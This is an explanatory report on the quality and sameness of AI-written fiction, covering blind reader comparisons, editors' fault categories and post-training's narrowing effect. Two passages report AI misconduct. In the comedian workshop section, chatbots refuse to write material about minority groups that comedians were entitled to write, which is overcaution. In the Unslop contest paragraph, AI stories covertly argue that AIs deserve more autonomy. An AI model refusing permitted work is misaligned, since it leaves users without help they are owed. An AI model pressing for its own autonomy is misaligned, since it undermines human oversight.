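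The other objection is that fast writers crowd out slow ones. Hart states it as a challenge: if she can generate a book in a day and a rival needs six months, "who's going to win the race?" The number of books is certainly growing. The Week reports that self-published titles in the United States rose 39 percent in 2025 to 3.5 million, which accounts for nearly all of that year's growth in new books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts new e-books at over 300,000 a month by late 2025, up from about 100,000 in 2020–22, and finds that average quality fell. (NBER is the National Bureau of Economic Research, and its researchers measured quality mainly by how many ratings a book attracted from readers.)

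Some users answer that AI is here to stay and that authors have to adapt. One BookBub respondent says that all that matters is making "quality products that readers love". Hart makes a similar point about returns, that readers will sort the good books from the bad. But readers can return only books they have found and bought, so returns don't help a novelist whose book is on the tenth page of search results, behind titles that took 45 minutes to make. Some AI users worry about this too. One, who belongs to a Facebook group whose members use AI to create books monthly, weekly and even daily, expects them to alienate readers who already struggle with the glut of books.

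## Experts' criticisms of AI prose and the results of blind comparisons

Professional writers who look closely at AI prose tend to complain about the same few things. But when readers do not know who wrote what, many of them prefer the AI version, and in one large experiment professional writers sometimes did too.

### What editors change in AI paragraphs

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) classified these complaints by recording what professional writers changed in AI paragraphs. They took paragraphs of published prose, mostly from short stories in The New Yorker, and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a writing instruction. They then divided the 1,057 instructions among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which wrote a new paragraph for each. They had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language and to focus on "nuance, simplicity, and subtext",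 so the professional writers were finding faults that the models had been asked to avoid.

In a pilot, eight writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, a common American training for literary authors, edited 200 paragraphs and labelled each change in their own words. They made roughly 1,600 changes under 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories, keeping only those that at least four of the writers had raised. Eighteen writers then edited the full set and made 8,035 changes, or nearly eight for every 200-word paragraph. They could label a change "Other" but did so only ten times. The categories are:

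- Awkward word choice and phrasing (28 percent of changes): words that do not quite fit, unclear pronouns, and hedges such as "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do.
- Poor sentence structure (20 percent): run-on sentences, missing transitions, and sentences that carry too many ideas.
- Unnecessary exposition (18 percent): telling readers what they already know or could work out.
- Cliché (17 percent): phrases and images that overuse has worn out.
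- Purple prose: ornate language that draws attention to itself and says little.
- Lack of specificity and detail: general statements where the reader needs a particular thing, person or thought.
- Tense inconsistency: slipping between past and present for no reason.

Purple prose, vagueness and tense slips make up the remaining 17 percent. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers saw no significant difference in quality between them. Fiction averaged 4.5 on a ten-point scale after the researchers adjusted for harsh and generous graders.

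The AI paragraphs that scored well had fewer clichés and awkward phrases than the others, but they still had about as much unnecessary exposition and vagueness.

All the paragraphs were machine-written, so the counts don't show how many changes the same editors would have made to a human draft. The editors also disagreed with each other. When three of them worked on the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 changes per paragraph and the others about six. Two of them objected to the description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one called it a cliché and rewrote it, while the other called it redundant and cut it. The categories are useful for describing bad prose, but they don't measure it precisely.

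### A faulty passage and a repair

The following invented passage has all seven faults. It uses the two sisters from the earlier example, who are clearing out their late mother's kitchen.

> The kitchen seemed to hold its breath as Ruth opened the drawer. A heavy silence hung between the sisters, thick with the weight of unspoken words. Inside lay a letter, its creased pages whispering of secrets long buried. Her heart pounds as she reads it. Ruth felt a mix of anger and sorrow, because she now understood that Nell had been hiding her debts from everyone, and in that moment she realised that the people we love most are often the ones we know least.

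"Seemed to hold" is an awkward hedge. The heavy silence, the buried secrets and the pounding heart are clichés, and the whispering pages are purple prose. The fourth sentence slips into the present tense. The letter and the debts are vague. The last sentence is too long, explains what Ruth feels and why, and adds a moral. The passage also contains "weight of", "unspoken" and "mix of", which the researchers found much more often in the AI paragraphs than in the published ones.

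An editor might turn it into this:

> Ruth tipped the drawer out on the table: takeaway menus, a dead torch, their mother's spare glasses. Under the menus was a letter from a loan company in Leeds. It had Nell's name on it and a balance of £11,400. "Do you want her glasses?" Nell asked from the sink. Ruth slid the letter back under the menus. "You have them," she said.

Some of this repair is cutting, which any careful editor could do. But the menus, the loan company and the sum are new details that no rule for tidying sentences would have supplied. The repair also adds subtext, the meaning that characters leave unstated. Ruth hides the letter and talks about the glasses, and because the passage doesn't say what she feels, the reader has to decide whether she is protecting her sister or saving the letter for later.

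### Faults that show only in whole stories

A paragraph is too short to show how a story develops. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists complaints about AI fiction from earlier research, including repetition, a lack of subtext, and moralistic, predictable endings.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in more recent models. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer the premise of each, and had five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write stories from the premises. The human and machine stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about each story's plot, characters, structure and style. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with them.

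| | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 69% | 46% |
| The ending rests on inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

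Some of these differences are hard to call faults. Screenwriting teachers usually tell students to let the hero's choices drive the ending, and the AI stories do that more often than the human ones. Writing teachers also tell students to show emotion instead of naming it. The AI stories do this to excess, with tightening chests and cold sweat, while human authors are much more willing to write that somebody was afraid. But the AI stories tend to state their themes instead of showing them. The narrator spells out the theme in three out of four AI stories, compared with about half of the human ones.

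Russell and colleagues also found tighter causal chains in the AI stories than in the human ones, which jump around in time and leave more loose ends. This does not fit another common complaint, that AI fiction loses track of cause and effect. The complaint may still be fair for books, because a model may be able to keep a single line of events in order for 5,000 words but lose track of several over 80,000. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, who read an AI-written book that someone had misrepresented to him, wrote in an August 2025 blog post that it "wasn't terrible" page by page, but that over a longer stretch AI "repeats and loses the plot" (Lawrence, 2025). Coral Hart had to run her drafts through AI again to fix dropped plot threads, which suggests that the problem had not gone away by late 2026.

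Editing the sentences does little to change these habits. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove the seven kinds of fault in the editors' classification. A classifier that used only narrative choices distinguished the rewritten stories from human ones almost as well as it had the originals. A novelist who polishes an AI draft line by line may therefore improve the prose without changing the tidy plot.

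AI writing is too predictable in its sentences as well as its plots. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 open models the beginnings of professionally written stories and compared each author's next sentence with the model's own. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, measured by the model's own probabilities. A model naturally assigns high probability to its own sentence, but the gap remained on measures that correct for this. More surprising writing also tended to get higher quality scores, though the benefit tailed off at the extreme.

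### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), since revised with many more readers, is the fullest test of whether readers would choose AI or human prose. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading MFA programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro and Han Kang. For each author, the researchers chose a real passage and prepared a detailed account of what happens in it. The writers received this account, a description of the author's style and 20 sample excerpts, and wrote their own version in up to 450 words. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages.

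The models imitated the same authors in two ways. In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the writers. For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the excerpts from their descriptions. They excluded the passage used in the test from the training data. Each of these 30 models wrote one passage.

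Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without being told that either came from a machine, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the version closer to it in style. The readers were the same 28 expert writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited online. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, for a total of 10,920 judgements.

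The passages based on a story by Junot Díaz show what fine-tuning changed. In the story, a man's fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. In the prompted version, by Gemini, the couple go to a beach, with "the sand stretching out like a metaphor for the distance between you". All three experts found the human imitation closer to Díaz, and one complained that the AI version told readers exactly what to conclude. The fine-tuned version is full of jokes and Spanish slang, and ends with the man hearing her cry in the bathroom. All three experts thought this version was closer to Díaz than the same human imitation.

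### What the odds ratios mean

The researchers report their results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the judges favoured AI writing and a value below 1 means they favoured human writing. When experts judged writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 for prompted AI and 1.87 for fine-tuned AI. For general readers, the ratios were 1.82 and 5.42. The size of these ratios is easy to misread.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p) / p. The study enters each judgement in its data twice, once for each passage, and the odds ratio divides the AI passage's odds by the human passage's:

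odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The ratio is therefore the square of the odds that AI wins a comparison. To recover those odds, one takes the square root.

Experts preferred the style of fine-tuned AI to that of the human writer 74 percent of the time, according to the study's supplementary tables. The study's odds ratio for this result was 8.16, the largest for experts. This does not mean that they chose AI about eight times as often as the human version, or 89 percent of the time. The odds that they chose AI are the square root of 8.16, or 2.86 to 1, which is equivalent to 74 percent. The experts made 270 judgements on this question, and the figures fit 200 choices for AI and 70 for the human writer.

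Percentages make the results easier to compare:

| Question and readers | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, experts | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, experts | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

With prompting alone, experts clearly preferred the human writers, while general readers leaned towards AI on quality and had no preference on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred AI on both quality and style. The experts' preference for AI on quality was modest (95 percent confidence interval about 52 to 63 percent), and their judgement of style changed far more than their judgement of quality. In the larger sample, general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin than experts did after fine-tuning,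 although an earlier analysis with fewer general readers had suggested that the two groups came to agree.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper with the same experts and 131 general readers, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62 percent after fine-tuning. These figures differ from those in the table but do not contradict them, because they are shares of pairs won by majority vote, not of individual choices.

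In the companion paper, general readers explaining their choices tended to praise flow and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences worked. The question may have favored smooth prose, because it listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria and did not mention originality. But both groups answered the same question, so its wording cannot explain why they disagreed about prompted AI.

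The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them when they had preferred AI writing. Many lost confidence in their own taste. Some decided that process and intention matter more in writing than the quality of the result, which is close to Nick Cave's view. That position is reasonable, but it is less persuasive when adopted after seeing the results.

### What the experiment leaves open

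The human passages came from promising writers near the start of their careers. The researchers left the 50 authors' own passages out of the quality test because readers might recognise them or find them online. The result therefore shows that a model trained on Margaret Atwood's books can beat a talented younger writer at imitating her for a page, not that AI writes better than Atwood.

The fine-tuned models also had far more to learn from, since each had trained on an author's complete works, on average nearly 600 times as much text as the prompt contained. The writers received only the 20 samples, although they chose which authors to imitate and may have known the books well. The comparison fairly reflects how the technology would compete with people, because a machine can study everything an author has published in a short time, but it is a less fair test of skill given equal preparation.

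The study also used only 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one for each author, and compared each with three human-written passages. More readers would make the results for those passages more certain, but would not show how well the models usually write. The researchers report that, across all readers, fine-tuned AI won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. General readers outnumbered experts seven to one, so this result mostly reflects general readers' judgments.

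The passages are too short to test plot, character development or structure, as the companion paper acknowledges. No one wrote in their own voice, either. By December 2026 the models were several generations old, so a newer one might win over expert readers without fine-tuning.

A more basic objection is that imitation is a contrived task, since novelists do not usually take a summary of somebody else's scene and write it in somebody else's style. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* replies that imitation has been part of learning to write since classical rhetoric, and that young writers still do it. The novelist Benjamin Nugent has admitted that he spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. The paper also argues that style and content are not really separate, because the same events told in different sentences make very different literature.

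This is a good defence of the task as a test of prose. But the summary already specified what happens, to whom and in what order, and *StoryScope* found that models make these decisions, among others, too tidily. Both sides worked under the same restriction, but it probably handicapped the human writers more, since they had to give up their own material and voice. For the copyright dispute, though, the task is hardly contrived, because someone who wanted to sell imitations of a living novelist would do almost exactly what the researchers did.

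### Flash fiction, a newspaper quiz and poems

Lawrence has run a less formal test in which the writers did use their own voices. He and three other fantasy novelists, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, each wrote a demon story of about 350 words. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* names ChatGPT 5 as the model that wrote four more. Readers of Lawrence's blog rated all eight stories and guessed which were by humans. Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown* reports that people still did better when he tried this two years earlier.

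Readers in Lawrence's test did no better than chance at telling AI stories from human ones, according to results quoted in the forum thread *Algorithms and automation* (2025). The AI stories scored higher on average, and the top-rated story was one of them. This is probably the test in which Brandon Sanderson could not tell AI passages from Hobb's.

With only four stories on each side, a single good or bad one could shift the averages. The number of votes also fell from 964 on the first story to 474 on the last, so the later ratings come from readers who kept going. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025), Lawrence writes "I hate that AI can do this", and adds that the authors normally write long books, while AI does best at flash fiction. He chose the form for that reason, arguing that a test teaches little if its outcome is obvious in advance.

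Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction* argues more harshly that only one of the eight stories, a human one, was competently written and that most of the others were atrocious. If so, the test shows that AI can match good novelists when they write poorly in a form they rarely use. Another reader, in *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart*, identified all eight correctly and found it easy. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so among several hundred voters one or two would likely do it by luck. But this reader was confident beforehand and could list the clues, which makes skill more likely. A few readers can be able to tell AI fiction from human fiction even when average accuracy is no better than chance.

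In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson of The New York Times published a much larger test, an online quiz. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54 percent preferred the AI passages, according to the revised version of Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's paper. With so many readers, the margin is unlikely to be due to chance, but the design had problems. The quiz makers asked Claude to pick a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude chose the human writing it was compared with, and that not all of it was especially good. Claude also started from a finished human passage, so the idea for each piece came from a person.

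FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) points out that such short extracts do not need sustained coherence, and predicts that longer ones would favour people for now. The quiz's feedback was also not neutral. A comment on *Hot take problems with AI prose* pointed out that the quiz told readers who preferred the human passages that they might be "sharply attuned" to great writing, but told those who preferred AI that this did not make AI "better".

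An earlier study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), cited in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), had a similar result for poetry. It found AI poems "Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry" and more highly rated. The readers were not experts, and the poems were imitations of well-known poets by ChatGPT 3.5, a weak model by later standards. Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand, which matches the reasons general readers gave in the imitation experiment. Readers' preference for a text can therefore reflect its simplicity as much as the skill of the writing.

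### Where quality stood in late 2026

One can no longer safely say that machines write worse than trained people in passages of a few hundred words. General readers tend to like AI passages at least as much as human ones, and expert readers slightly preferred them once a model had learned an author's style. *Fabula* notes that models' apparent skill at creative writing has kept improving with new releases. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best models can recognise AI prose, so it still has common traits, though these do not necessarily make it bad.

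The complaint about missing subtext may also need revising. In 2026 a contest called Unslop invited AI-written fiction. In comments quoted in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern found that a large share of the stories were subtle allegories about chatbots, typically about how powerless AIs are and why they deserve more autonomy. Most of the judges had not noticed. Almost any story about a loyal servant can look like such an allegory to someone searching for one. But if Gwern is right, the problem with these stories is that too many share the same subtext, not that they lack it.

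None of these tests asked readers to finish a novel, so their results may not apply to novels. Lawrence's 2025 verdict on an AI-written book is one reader's opinion of one book. The habits that Russell and colleagues measured are probably a better guide. A reader may not mind a narrator who explains the theme of a short story, but is likely to tire of it by the tenth chapter of a novel. A novel without subplots also has to hold attention for 300 pages with a single plot.

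Screenwriters have reason to be careful about applying these results to scripts. An audience hears only a screenplay's dialogue, so the ability to imitate a novelist's prose matters much less there, and structure and dialogue matter more. Film audiences often enjoy a tidy plot, which may suit the models, but actors need lines in which characters avoid saying what they mean, and a scene in which two people debate the film's theme gives them little to play.

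## Why AI writing tends towards sameness

Homogenisation is the tendency of works made with the same models to resemble one another, so it can only be seen by comparing several works. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times for a short story that starts "Without a goodbye". In three of the results, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam looks for an explanation. An editor who received all three would suspect plagiarism, although each is a passable opening on its own.

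Sameness is a separate fault from dullness, since a memoir can be dull and still resemble no other book. The blind comparisons of AI and human prose mostly had readers judge one or two passages at a time, so they could measure the quality of the AI texts but not how similar they were to each other. A tool can also improve every text people write with it while making those texts less varied as a group.

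### Better stories, less variety

The evidence for this began with *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In the study, 293 people in Britain, not selected for writing ability, wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers had no help. The rest could request three-sentence story ideas from GPT-4, some only one and others up to five, and nearly nine in ten did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

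Access to one idea raised ratings for novelty by 5.4 percent, and access to five raised them by 8.1 percent. Ratings for "usefulness", meaning here that a story suited its audience and might be publishable, rose by 3.7 and 9.0 percent. Doshi and Hauser had first given everyone a quick creativity test, which was to name ten words as different from each other as possible. With five ideas, low scorers' stories improved by 10.7 percent in novelty and up to 26.6 percent in how well written they seemed, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

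To measure similarity, the researchers turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and calculated how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and five ideas raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of that range. These percentages are a rough measure because a range depends on the two most extreme stories, but both increases were too large to put down to chance.

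Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of generative AI to a social dilemma. Each writer does better with it, but readers have less variety to choose from if everyone uses it. A writer who gives it up loses the whole benefit and adds very little to that variety.

The writers could not copy and paste the AI ideas, so they wrote every sentence themselves, and the stories still became more alike. This suggests that taking plots from a chatbot is enough to make stories more similar, though many authors who refuse to use generated prose see no harm in it. However, the experiment made similarity more likely than ordinary use would, because the button sent GPT-4 the same one-line request for everyone with the same topic. A novelist who describes her own half-finished plot would send a different request from anyone else's.

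### Later experiments

Several studies found the same pattern in other kinds of writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. In another study it cites, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas than people who brainstormed without it.

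Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use the tool. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's study by generating 300 plots with ten AI personas and confirmed that the plots were varied. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same setup, and is not an inherent limit of generative AI.

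Sameness also depends on how people and AI divide the work. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) measured how similar a group's stories were in genre. The score was 0.53 when people wrote alone and about 0.59 when AI did most of the creative work. It did not rise significantly when people helped come up with the idea and outline the story.

The effect can reverse over time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed networks of storytellers through repeated rounds. The AI-only network started with the most varied stories but lost variety, while the network that mixed people and AI started with less variety and ended with the most. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most research has covered only a few fixed arrangements of people, models and tasks. AI help can make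 stories more alike, particularly when many people ask one model for a premise, but it does not always do so.

### How post-training narrows a model's choices

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To see whether raters do too, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked which answer a base model found more probable. Raters tended to score the more probable one as more helpful. The reward that a model learns from is then roughly:

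reward = true quality + α × log P(answer under the base model)

If raters had no taste for the familiar, α would be zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Post-training looks for answers with a high reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model from drifting too far from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the result is:

P(after) ∝ P(before)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

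Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to the power γ then increases the lead of whichever answer was already most likely. This does little harm when one answer is correct. In fiction, where many continuations may be equally good, the most familiar one becomes the most likely.

The formula applies to whole answers, but its effect is easier to see with one word. Suppose five equally good words could follow "She put the letter back in the", and that α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, so γ is 3. The starting probabilities and β are invented. Each word's new probability is its old probability cubed, divided by the sum of all five cubes. The probability of "drawer" rises from 40 percent to 67 percent (0.064 ÷ 0.0955).

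| Next word | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| drawer | 40% | 67.0% |
| envelope | 30% | 28.3% |
| box | 15% | 3.5% |
| Bible | 10% | 1.0% |
| fridge | 5% | 0.1% |

Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy falls from 2.01 bits to 1.15, equivalent to going from a choice among about four equally likely words to a choice among about 2.2.

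A writer who gets "drawer" will see nothing wrong with it. The change is visible only when different writers' results are compared. The chance that two writers get the same word, calculated as the sum of the squared probabilities, rises from 29 percent to 53 percent. Over ten independent choices like this one, the chance that they get the same word every time rises from about one in 280,000 to one in 570.

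Measurements on Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, support part of this account. Zhang and colleagues had versions of the model continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, the score was 20.8 percent, and after preference tuning it was 10.8 percent. Preference tuning nearly halved the remaining variety, but about 70 percent of the total loss came before it, so raters' taste cannot be the whole explanation.

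*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training a model to imitate sample answers can make its writing either less varied or more varied than the human writing it learns from, depending on the model and the data. Format also seems to matter. Chatbots format each conversation with hidden markers that show who is speaking, and Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers alone considerably restrict what a model writes.

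Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random each draw is, would completely undo the narrowing in the example above, because a higher temperature flattens probabilities just as γ sharpens them. But it flattens them everywhere, including after "Once upon a", where only one word fits, and the text soon stops making sense. Yun and colleagues found that answers remained too similar even at high temperatures.

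### How predictable professional writers are

Sui found in February 2026 that professional authors' sentences are typically two to four times as unpredictable to a model as the model's own. The study used short stories that The New Yorker published between 2010 and 2019, and a second set that skilled writers wrote in workshops.

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token. In the example above, "drawer" has a surprise of 0.6 bits after post-training and "fridge" has 9.6. An author who puts the letter in the fridge may be careless or may have had an excellent idea, but the surprise is the same in both cases.

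For every base model, authors' sentences were 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as the model's own, near the bottom of the range. Post-training usually widened this gap, though it barely changed in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small. The gap widened most in Google's small Gemma 3 4B, where the ratio for New Yorker stories rose from 2.2 to 3.9. In the OLMo 2 family, post-training widened the gap by 38 percent in the smallest model but only 8 percent in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are probably much larger, so their gap could be smaller still.

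Sui puts more weight on a second kind of measure, how predictable a sentence is from the text before it. The models' sentences were also more predictable than the authors' by this measure, and the difference was about a quarter larger for creative writing than for news or essays. Sui argues that fiction needs this uncertainty. Its link with quality is consistent but weak, with correlations of around 0.1, and the quality scores came from a language model trained on experts' preferences. Less predictable sentences would make two AI stories from the same prompt less likely to match, but would not by themselves make the fiction much better.

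### Different models, similar answers

Writers as a group may gain little variety by using different companies' models, because the models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. It then compared the answers' embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

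Some of the models' answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both returned "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues could not establish why the answers were so similar, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from each other's models.

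They also found that the models used to score answers during training probably contribute to the sameness. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. The scoring models agreed less with people when people thought competing answers were about equally good. A model trained on such scores will learn to favour one answer where people would have accepted several.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that Jiang and colleagues overstated their case. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject, length and tone even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs, for example one answer describing time as a river and another as a thief, score about 0.7, and between 20 and 32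 percent of them exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

They also rechecked the paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent used the river, 13.6 percent used the weaver, and the rest used rarer ideas such as a glacier or a calligrapher. In data from the original researchers, 90.2 percent used the river. The correction therefore makes this example look more uniform. But time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how similar the models' answers usually are.

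### Attempts to restore variety

Users can do something about sameness with prompts alone. In verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks for five answers and the probability of each, instead of one answer. A request for one joke tends to return the most typical joke, whereas the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is itself a range. By the researchers' automatic measure, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. They also asked people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

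| | One text per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse, though it tested questions with many short answers, not stories. The basic version of verbalized sampling also lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models, according to an automatic rater. More elaborate versions, such as one that has the model reason first, avoided the loss in larger models. Somebody also still has to choose among the five. If writers share the raters' taste for the familiar, many will pick the most typical option and lose much of the gain.

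Rewording the prompt adds less variety than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most models would say and do something else. The answers varied more, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the added variety may have been in phrasing.

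Developers can also train for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the main methods. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when selecting examples for preference tuning, Chung and colleagues give unusual answers more weight, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. These methods could help people who never learn a special prompt, but only someone who controls a model's training can apply them. Developers have reason to hesitate because they sell one assistant for every purpose, and an unusual answer to a medical question is more likely to be wrong than original.

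Fine-tuning separate models avoids that conflict. A model trained on Junot Díaz's books does not write like one trained on Margaret Atwood's. If novelists each used a model trained on their own work, their books might stay as different from one another as before, although each author could become more repetitive.

### Western defaults

When writing becomes more alike, it moves towards the habits of a particular group. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with a single key.

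The average similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Pieces within each group also became more alike, but by less. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing. Software that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time without AI and 83.5 percent with it. For the leave requests, which name no foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 percent to 60 percent, not far above guessing. Corrected grammar does not explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

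The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they had in mind, but the AI still affected how they described it. One participant who wrote without AI described chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the recipe and lemon pickle and date chutney on the side. Another, who used AI, praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". That description would suit many other dishes, and it reads as if the writer were introducing biryani to foreigners.

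Paid online workers wrote these pieces, which were about 50 words long, and a novelist would probably reject more suggestions than they did. But some web browsers now turn on this kind of suggestion by default, and writers have no place to explain where they are from, as they would with a chatbot.

### Comedians and material that models refuse

Safety rules also narrow output by ruling some material out. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and then discussed the results. Most found the jokes bland. One compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The models averaged 54.6 on a 100-point index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent.

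The comedians also complained that the models refused to write material about certain minority groups, or from their point of view, and some called this censorship. Comedians from such groups often turn an insult against the people who use it. Whether that is offensive depends on who is speaking and to whom, which a filter that works only on the words cannot detect. A comedian from a minority may therefore get less help with material about their own life than someone whose life doesn't involve subjects the filter blocks.

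The sample probably favoured the models, since it left out comedians who avoid AI. But the researchers had expected complaints about blandness and censorship, and may have encouraged such complaints by asking about both. The models are also three years old. Coral Hart's experience with Grok, which writes sex scenes that other chatbots handle badly, suggests that the limits now vary between developers.

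### Genres, manuals and writing schools

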